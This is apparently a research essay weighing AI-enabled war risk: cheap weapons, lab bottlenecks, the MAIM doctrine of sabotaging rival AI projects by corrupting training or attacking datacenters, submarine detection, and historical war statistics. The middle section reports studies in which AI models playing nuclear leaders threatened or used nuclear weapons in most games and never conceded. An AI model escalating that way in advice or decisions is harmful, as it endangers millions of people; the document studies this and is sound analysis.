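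Additional warheads also kill fewer and fewer people once an enemy has hit the largest cities. The largest war that Xia and colleagues consider would kill 360 million people directly. Killing everyone on Earth would mean only about 23 times as many deaths, so a thousandfold increase in warheads could not cause a thousandfold increase in deaths. Cheap production would matter more if it let many new countries afford arsenals, or if rivals feared falling behind. Binder calculates that a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's output.

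### Weapons that become cheap to design

The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses more on small groups and weak states than on great powers. It argues that AI will help people design cheap and very lethal weapons, and that AI itself will keep getting cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and that less than three years later, processing the same amount with a better model cost about four cents.

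AI's effect on weapons production depends on how much of a weapon's cost is expertise. If AI made expertise free, a weapon whose cost was 90 percent expertise would become ten times cheaper, but one whose cost was 10 percent expertise would become only 10 percent cheaper. The essay classes biological, chemical and cyber weapons as depending mostly on expertise. Nuclear weapons also require enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, which expertise alone can't replace. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80 percent of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 percent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

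AI cannot yet fully substitute for expertise, as the novices' results in Active Site's trial showed. The essay's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where an AI agent can both design the weapon and use it.

Samuel Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to rank weapons by how soon AI might make them more dangerous. Martin asked nine questions about each of eight technologies, including whether the research needs physical experiments, whether robots could do the manufacturing, whether treaties or defenses exist, and whether the result could be worse than a nuclear war. "Transformative AI" in the table means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

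| Technology | When AI might make it more dangerous | Could it be worse than a nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Within about 5 years | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Within about 5 years | No, unless the world is very heavily automated |
| Autonomous drones | After 5 years, before transformative AI | Possible but unlikely |
| Automated strategic command | After 5 years, before transformative AI | Probably not |
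| Faster weapons research | After 5 years, before transformative AI | Probably not by itself |
| Advanced nuclear arms | With transformative AI, in 10–30 years | Plausibly |
| Nanotechnology weapons | With transformative AI, in 10–30 years | Plausibly |
| Weapons in orbit | With transformative AI, in 10–30 years | Plausibly |

Martin describes these judgments as a first pass, and they are now two years old. Martin seems right to place cyberattacks early, since AI models have taken over AISI's best-defended test network without help. Biological weapons are the only technology in the table that Martin considers both near-term and potentially worse than a nuclear war. The other weapons that might be worse need new hardware, major scientific advances or both.

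The table lists faster weapons research as a separate danger. Martin thinks it could be destabilizing even if no single weapon became deadlier. A drone swarm might go from an idea to mass production in one year instead of 15, and a small team could perhaps work in secret. Martin also thinks the need for physical feedback and robots could slow this research considerably.

### How much experiments slow research

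AI should speed up the development of small, cheap weapons more than that of large, expensive ones, because new weapons have to be tested physically. Ukrainian drone makers can change a design within weeks, since each drone is cheap and soldiers quickly report whether it works. By contrast, Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and first flew it in 2006, but the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2024. AI could probably help with the software problems that caused some of that delay, but pilots still had to fly the aircraft to find its faults.

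In one version of their equation, MacAskill and Moorhouse added physical limits by assuming that laboratory work and equipment account for 30 percent of research and do not grow. Achieving a century of progress in a decade then requires roughly 7,400-fold growth in the amount of thinking, which is much more than 620-fold but far less than the ten-million-fold growth in their conservative scenario. However, the calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments.

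A footnote covers a less favorable case, in which researchers must finish one experiment before starting the next, so extra thinkers soon have little to do. Ten million times as much effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, and the paper acknowledges that its case "no longer seems clear". Progress would reach that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grew steadily, progress would average about seven times the usual rate, giving roughly 70 years of progress in ten years, and less if the equation allowed for ideas becoming harder to find.

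Scientists already report that testing is holding them back. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI was less helpful in the laboratory.

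Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is like having about 21 percent more research time. If every researcher gained that much, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation implies that progress would be about 15 percent faster, which is useful but far short of a tenfold speedup.

Other studies of scientists' work also suggest that AI helps with some tasks much more than others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. In the paper's survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who signed up for a ChatGPT plan may be more enthusiastic about AI than most. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains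 short".

Experiments may not always be such a severe limit, even though the backlog is growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could choose the most informative experiments, plan them in great detail and reuse old data. Laboratories would also have more reason to buy robots if they had thousands of promising ideas to test. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, was interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) and thinks discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. If AI improved at those tasks, the survey's findings would soon be out of date.

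The limits are already weaker in software, where programs can run and check many experiments without laboratory work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day a person worked, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), though an agent's day may be worth less than a person's.

### What mathematics and protein design show

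AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence that it can do original research, not only repeat what people already know. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard calculations. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

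These proofs are much weaker evidence that AI would speed up work on weapons, because a computer can check a proof line by line and mathematicians do not have to build anything to find out whether it is right. Better mathematics helps most with weapons when calculation is the obstacle, as in codebreaking or some engineering simulations, but a country that lacks plutonium still has to produce it.

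Protein design is closer to weapons research because the results have to work in the physical world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. The tests found evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

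With that success rate, a laboratory needs to test about nine proteins on average to find one that binds, so AI can save a great deal of work even when its designs still have to be tested. But binding is a single property that a laboratory can measure directly. Whether a disease would spread through a population depends on many other properties, and an attacker could not easily test that in advance. The protein results make it more plausible that AI will speed up biological research, including research that could be misused, but they do not show that it can design a pandemic.

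Testing a nuclear weapon is much harder than testing a protein. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories use computer simulations to judge whether its warheads still work. Simulation can therefore replace some experiments, but these simulations draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier American tests. A country without such records would have much less data for its AI to learn from, and other governments would probably detect any full-scale test it carried out.

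## Whether AI makes war between great powers more likely

Existing nuclear arsenals could kill as many people as the world wars did, so AI could cause deaths on that scale without new weapons, just by making nuclear war more likely. The largest war that Xia and colleagues considered would kill 360 million people directly. Each percentage point added to the probability of such a war would add 3.6 million expected deaths, not counting famine. That is about seven times the expected harm in the worst of the invented examples of deliberate pandemics.

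AI might make war between great powers more likely in several ways. A government might attack a rival because it expected AI to give the rival a decisive advantage. AI might help an attacker find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. It might also lead officials to make hasty or mistaken decisions during a crisis.

### The expectation of a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to popularize the idea that superintelligence would decide the military balance. Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over AI research, compress years of progress into months, and then speed up weapons development in the same way. His main example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed about 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might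 even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. He wanted the United States to secure such a lead over China, partly so that it would have room to slow down and make its systems safe.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. North Korea is decades behind the United States in most military technology, but its few dozen warheads have made an American attack very unattractive. A technological lead is therefore decisive against a nuclear power only if it also removes that power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, from "strategic monopoly", an advantage that overturns it.

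Expecting AI to give one country a decisive advantage could cause a war even if the expectation was wrong. Singer (2026) points out in the AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that countries could fall behind in earlier arms races without losing everything. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, but the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads. Many policymakers seem to think AI is different and that whoever falls behind will never catch up. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world.

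An example with invented numbers shows how this belief could lead to an attack. Suppose a leader thinks that domination by a rival would be five times as bad as the war an attack would start. An attack that was certain to stop the rival's AI project would seem worthwhile if the leader thought the project had more than a 20 percent chance of leading to domination. If the attack had only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 40 percent.

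Governments have faced this choice before. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but they left it alone, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Those officials could expect the United States to remain much stronger than China for decades, however, and a leader who believed Aschenbrenner's forecast would have no such assurance about a rival.

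### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American crash program to build superintelligence. It was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They think China would not wait to find out whether the program succeeded, because the Americans could use the system to dominate China if they kept control of it, and the system could threaten everyone if they lost control.

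"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, and that fear of sabotage could keep every country from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would probably start with espionage, then secretly corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail. If that failed, it could openly attack the datacenter's cooling or power supply, first with software and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

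Hendrycks and colleagues argue that datacenters are too fragile to protect. Missiles can reach any building above ground. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They want governments to keep datacenters vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that neither would feel safe enough to attack. They also want governments to put large datacenters far from cities, tell one another what would provoke each kind of attack, and allow inspections so that datacenters that only run chatbots aren't bombed.

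This arrangement requires each government to know how far its rivals have got. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that they would. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the air, but some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened. Superintelligence would leave no such evidence, and its own developers might take time to agree on what they had built. Spies could count a rival's chips, but a country with better methods could be far ahead of another with the same number.

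With poor information, a government might miss a dangerous AI project until it was too late, or attack a harmless one because of a rumor. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, although the United States was ahead. A similar mistake about AI could lead to missile strikes on datacenters.

It is also unclear what should count as a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI companies hand over more of their research to AI every few months, and there is no obvious day on which this becomes a bid for dominance. China might find a project intolerable and sabotage it at a stage that American officials considered routine, and they would then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

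Even a well-aimed attack might achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret program. A trained model is easier to replace than a reactor because its owner can keep copies elsewhere, and researchers would still know how they made it. Destroying datacenters would slow the project down, because replacing the chips and buildings would take time, but it would also give the victim a strong reason to retaliate.

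Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is also a weaker deterrent, because a company that blamed its failures on faulty software would try again. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help hide an attack. A government might also blame an ordinary failure on its rival.

Despite these weaknesses, rivals might well sabotage such a project, as governments have sabotaged nuclear programs with uncertain results. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that countries will attack one another's AI projects than as a reason to expect the threat of attack to keep the peace. "Superintelligence Strategy" treats MAIM as a temporary standoff during which governments could negotiate inspections.

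### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. An enemy knows where silos and airfields are, so several countries also put warheads on submarines or truck-mounted missiles, which they can move and hide. Amodei worries that AI could find these submarines. AI could combine sonar, satellite images and radar to search far more of the ocean and countryside than human analysts can, and future sensors might detect the faint disturbances a submarine leaves in the water.

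An attacker would need to be almost perfect to escape retaliation. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of sinking all ten. Even if the chance for each submarine rises to 99 percent, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives, and an American missile submarine carries roughly 90 warheads. However, the chances would not be fully independent, because a new sensor that worked against one submarine would probably work against others of the same design. Britain and France usually have only one missile submarine each at sea, so they would be vulnerable much sooner than the United States.

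Rehman expects AI to speed up the contest between hiding and finding without ending it. The hiding side could use AI to put false images into a satellite feed, or build underwater drones that sound like submarines. Both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Rehman thinks the advantage will keep shifting from one side to the other, and that neither side will be able to tell quickly how large its lead is.

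Recent wars give some reason to doubt that a search can find every hidden missile. Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991 and never confirmed destroying one. In the 2026 war with Iran, Singer reports, American and Israeli forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets, and American drones waited overhead for hidden missiles to appear. These forces were much better equipped than the coalition had been, but Iran was still launching missiles and drones long after the first strikes. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, a single one that escaped the search could have destroyed a city.

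A country might react dangerously just because it believed its forces were no longer hidden. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, made this point to the World Economic Forum (2018), saying that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". A government that feared losing its missiles might build more of them, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or arrange for them to fire without its orders. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if an attack destroys the leadership. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

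Rehman thinks uncertainty could also make war less likely, because a government that suspects half the submarines on its screens are decoys has less reason to risk a first strike. This is persuasive for the near future, since an attacker must find nearly all of the defender's weapons to prevent retaliation. It is less reassuring if one country gains a decade's worth of new sensor technology before its rival can develop countermeasures, as Aschenbrenner expects.

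### AI models in simulated crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of how AI models behave when they play the leaders of nuclear powers. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

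The models led two rival superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without a ranking. Nine games had no stated deadline, and in 12 the models were told that time was limited. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew about the replacement.

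The 95 percent figure that newspapers gave for how often the models turned to nuclear weapons is a share of games, not decisions, and it refers to two different results that happen to be the same. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives this first result in its headline, then quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning the use of smaller, battlefield weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explains that at least one side used such a weapon in 20 of the 21 games.

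The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the times it played.

| Model | Nuclear threats or preparations | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still extreme action. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of those against other models. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only about a quarter of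 the time.

Some of this probably reflects the design of the game. According to the LessWrong forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, accidents could only make a crisis worse and happened only after a model had already reached the nuclear level. Every game also had a winner, so a model that backed down was accepting defeat in a contest where nobody would really die. No people played, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful.

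A larger study suggests that models choose nuclear options much less often when they make a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by international relations experts, in several versions. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using them most often, but in only 1.9 percent of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

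The two sets of results differ less than they appear to, because Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 8 percent chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn, it would make at least one in about 74 percent of games. At 23 percent per turn, it would do so in about 98 percent. The same calculation explains less of the nuclear use. If each player had an independent 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, nuclear use would occur in about 46 percent of games, roughly half the share Payne found. The models in his games were reacting to opponents that also kept escalating, which could account for much of the difference.

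Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. An official who asked a model once and took the answer as considered advice could be relying partly on chance. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### Leaders who keep control

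Singer thinks such simulations distract from the real danger because no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life. Politicians usually trust their own judgment, and authoritarian rulers are even less likely to give up control. China gives the chairman of its Central Military Commission sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that all nuclear powers could make the same commitment. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine have already made some version of it, all except Israel and North Korea.

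Perimeter and North Korea's announcement show that leaders might accept some automation in case they are killed. Even so, Singer is probably right that few would let a chatbot decide whether to start a war. He thinks AI makes people more likely to start one themselves, through arms races, false information and less time to decide. Railways and fast-firing artillery mostly helped defenders in the First World War, though generals had believed beforehand that they favored whoever attacked first. Singer hears similar confidence about AI today.

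In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in 2026 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, risk-perception psychologist Paul Slovic and security policy researcher Herbert Lin describe how this could happen even when the information is correct. Their article concerns what Slovic calls psychic numbing: people's feelings do not keep up with the number of victims, so two million deaths may seem hardly worse than 100,000.

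Their evidence comes from a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes in full. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win it, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and without further American deaths. Among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told that it would kill two million, 27.6 percent did. When participants later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

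Slovic and Lin fear that AI will put more pressure on this kind of judgment by delivering images, warnings and interpretations faster than officials can absorb them. In their example, an AI system correctly reports that an enemy's mobile missiles are moving, and a worried official wonders whether the enemy is preparing to attack. The official may then act as if an attack were coming, even though the system recommended nothing.

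The survey did not test AI, and it questioned members of the public at home rather than leaders with military advisers. It is much stronger evidence that people misjudge large numbers of deaths than that AI will make this worse. However, leaders have biases too. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence among four biases that may affect nuclear decisions, and thinks rulers with few institutional limits are freer to act on them. European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that AI advice can add new biases to those people already have.

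Less time would make all these errors harder to catch. Singer says leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response, and that maneuvering hypersonic missiles could leave them fewer than ten. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first few days and then had time to reject them. AI is only part of the reason for shorter warnings, though. Since the Cold War, submarines near an enemy's coast have been able to fire missiles that arrive in about ten minutes.

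### From smaller wars to a great-power war

A great-power war could also begin as a war between smaller countries. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected this route. Their model of direct escalation multiplies four terms:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create serious pressure to escalate × (1 − share of those that end in de-escalation)

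The model has no numerical values, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars in a year, 10 percent draw in great powers on opposing sides, 5 percent of those create serious pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse 98 percent of the resulting crises. The risk of great-power war is then 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.6 percent a year. If AI raised the 10 percent to 12 and the 5 percent to 7, and diplomats defused only 96 percent of crises, the risk would be about 2 percent. Most of the increase comes from the decline in de-escalation, which doubles the share of crises that diplomats fail to defuse.

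Kempkey and colleagues think AI could affect each of these terms. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to support one side in a distant war, and such a weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake. Faked videos could make it harder for governments to believe each other when they are trying to calm a crisis. They think the South China Sea is the most dangerous place, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in the United States under its defense treaty with the Philippines. They also cite India and Pakistan, which they say now have opposing great-power backers for the first time. It is doubtful that this is the first time, since the Soviet Union supported India in the two countries' 1971 war, while the United States and China supported Pakistan.

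The best evidence against them is the Cold War, when the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars without ever going to war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues reply that this took constant effort and some luck. It depended on direct communication, hours to decide, and a shared understanding of what would provoke a nuclear response. AI might weaken all three. The record is also too short to rule out a substantial danger. If there were 40 such wars, and each had a 7 percent chance of escalating, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none did. The count of zero also depends on definitions, because it leaves out the fighting between American and Chinese soldiers in Korea.

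A second model covers the indirect effects of smaller wars. It multiplies the normal rate of crises between great powers by the share that lead to war, then by a factor for how much smaller wars have damaged relations, where 1 means no effect. Smaller wars could raise this factor by breaking up alliances or by showing off new weapons that rivals rush to copy. In Ukraine, one AI system that scans drone video was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been sharing what they learn from the war. But cheap drones have also meant extremely heavy losses for forces that attack with tanks. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, new weapons could make governments less willing to start a war.

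Both models are more useful for organizing the argument than for measuring the danger. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether AI would raise or lower each term, and they say the total effect may be small. They do not compare this effect with the risk of a war that great powers start directly. Multiplying the terms also treats them as independent, although a great power that intervenes secretly may also be trying to avoid escalation. Their analysis gives a reason to expect some additional risk from smaller wars, but it does not estimate how much.

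### Better warning and verification

AI could also prevent some of the mistakes that lead to war. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. People had to check each one. AI that compared data from many sensors could dismiss more false alarms quickly and give officials more time to examine the remaining alarms.

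Even if AI reduced the number of false alarms, the remaining alarms would not be trustworthy. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. With 144 false alarms a year, as in that period, only about one alarm in 144,000 would be real. If AI removed 99 percent of the false alarms and missed no real attack, about one in 1,400 would be real. An officer would still be right to doubt any single alarm, but might find this harder after years of watching the system get things right. An enemy could also try to deceive the system with false signals.

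Mistakes by AI would be less dangerous in other uses. Software could label genuine photographs and videos so that officials can check where they came from, and Kempkey and colleagues note that companies are starting to adopt a standard for this. AI could also help a government show leaders several ways of ending a war without nuclear weapons. In the survey that Slovic and Lin describe, adding a worse nuclear strike to the options made the smaller one more popular, which suggests that the options leaders see can strongly affect what they choose.

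Verification might do the most to reduce the fear of a rival's secret breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an AI inspector could examine the code and commands at a datacenter and report only whether anyone there was building a forbidden system. The AI could then be deleted, so it wouldn't carry away the commercial or military secrets that a human inspector would inevitably learn. But both governments would have to trust the same inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

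## How the odds of an AI catastrophe compare with the odds of a very large war

Judging which danger is greater requires some idea of how likely each worst case is, as well as how bad it would be. Statisticians can estimate the odds of a very large war from two centuries of records, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so every estimate of its probability is someone's judgment. The two kinds of estimate look more alike than they are because both are given as percentages.

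### How often wars become very large

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large wars account for most of the deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed such a distribution and the average stayed the same, 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met them in random order could go a long time without seeing a giant and wrongly conclude that there were none.

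Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, proposed in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a formula called a power law, and that wars break out at random at a constant average rate. Clauset tested both ideas on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War dataset, and found that the record fits them well. His 2018 version of the formula is:

Pr(x) ∝ x^−α, for x ≥ x_min

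- Pr(x) is the probability that a war kills x people in battle, and ∝ means "is proportional to".
- α (alpha) reflects how quickly larger wars become rarer. Clauset's estimate is 1.53, which is low, so very large wars are not especially rare.
- x_min is the size above which the formula applies, 7,061 battle deaths. Of the 95 wars, 51 were at least this large.

The probability that a war in this group kills at least x people is therefore (x ÷ 7,061)^−0.53. However many people such a war has already killed, its death toll has about a 69 percent chance (2^−0.53) of at least doubling.

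The dataset records 16,634,907 battle deaths in the Second World War, about 2,356 times the minimum for the group. The chance that a war in the group is at least that deadly is therefore 2,356^−0.53, or 1.6 percent. Only 51 of the 95 wars are in the group, so the chance for any new war is about 0.9 percent, or one in 114. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so the chance of a war this deadly starting is about 0.46 percent in any year and about 37 percent over a century. This calculation assumes that wars keep breaking out at the same rate, that the size of one war does not affect the next, and that the formula still holds.

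Clauset averages over many versions of the fit instead of using only the best one, and gets a 43 percent chance over a century, or about 0.56 percent a year. Raising α to 1.60 lowers the chance over a century to 23 percent, and lowering it to 1.46 raises the chance to 55 percent, although both values of α are within one standard error of his estimate. These figures measure a war's size by battle deaths alone, so a war of this size could kill 60 to 80 million people once civilians are included.

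*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a much longer record that includes civilian deaths. It covers 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, along with some mass killing by dictatorships. Conflicts with at least 50 million deaths came about 346 years apart on average, or 104 years apart after Cirillo and Taleb scaled old death tolls up to today's world population. That is a yearly chance of roughly 0.3 to 1 percent, a range that includes Clauset's figure. But the unscaled average rests on at most about six events, and historians' death-toll estimates for some of the early ones could be wrong by a factor of ten.

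### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined. The main evidence for a decline in war is the "long peace" since 1945, during which great powers have not fought each other directly, unless the Korean War counts. If Pinker is right, a rate calculated from wars since 1823 overstates the present danger.

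Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which a quarter of the wars in the dataset reached. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Even if the risk of large wars had stayed constant, there was a 62 percent chance of a period at least as peaceful as the second. Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. Cirillo and Taleb similarly found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are not evidence of a decline, though they add that their data are not evidence against a decline either.

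By a common count, great powers used to fight each other about twice a century. If that rate had continued, the chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 19 percent (0.98⁸¹), so going that long without one would be lucky but not extraordinary.

In his book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline in how often wars begin or how deadly they are, apart from fewer conflicts starting after the Cold War, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance per century of one that kills more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He thought that enormous wars have no special cause, and that a small war occasionally grows into a catastrophe because leaders who don't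 want to lose make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

The economist Michael Spagat defends Pinker in a review of Braumoeller's book. He says Pinker described an uneven and reversible decline, mostly since 1945, rather than the steady decline Braumoeller attacks. He accepts that wars have not become steadily less frequent since 1816, but thinks Braumoeller's argument about their size is weak. Braumoeller's tests did not find a difference between wars before and after the Second World War, but that does not show there is none. Braumoeller also applied his formula to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data.

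Other researchers get different answers by changing how they measure deadliness. *A new entry in the decline of war debate*, an analysis on HumanProgress, divided deaths by world population, compared wars before and after 1950 instead of 1945, and included civil wars. It rejected the idea that nothing had changed. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, found no trend in total battle deaths since 1816 but a decline relative to population. That decline might not mean that people have become more peaceful, because better medicine explains some of it. One soldier used to die for every three wounded, compared with about one for every ten in modern armies.

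The chapter also notes that several researchers now doubt the power law. Other formulas fit the recorded wars about as well, and some give much lower odds of a war far larger than the Second World War. The data cannot settle this because no such war has happened. More than half of the period Clauset studied also came before nuclear weapons, which have probably made great powers more reluctant to fight while making a war between them much deadlier. A yearly chance between 0.1 and 1 percent seems reasonable for a war as deadly as the Second World War, and the lower end is more plausible if Pinker's argument is right.

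### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on subjects such as politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Most of the median estimates in the table come from Rose Hadshar's account for the institute. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject.

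| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

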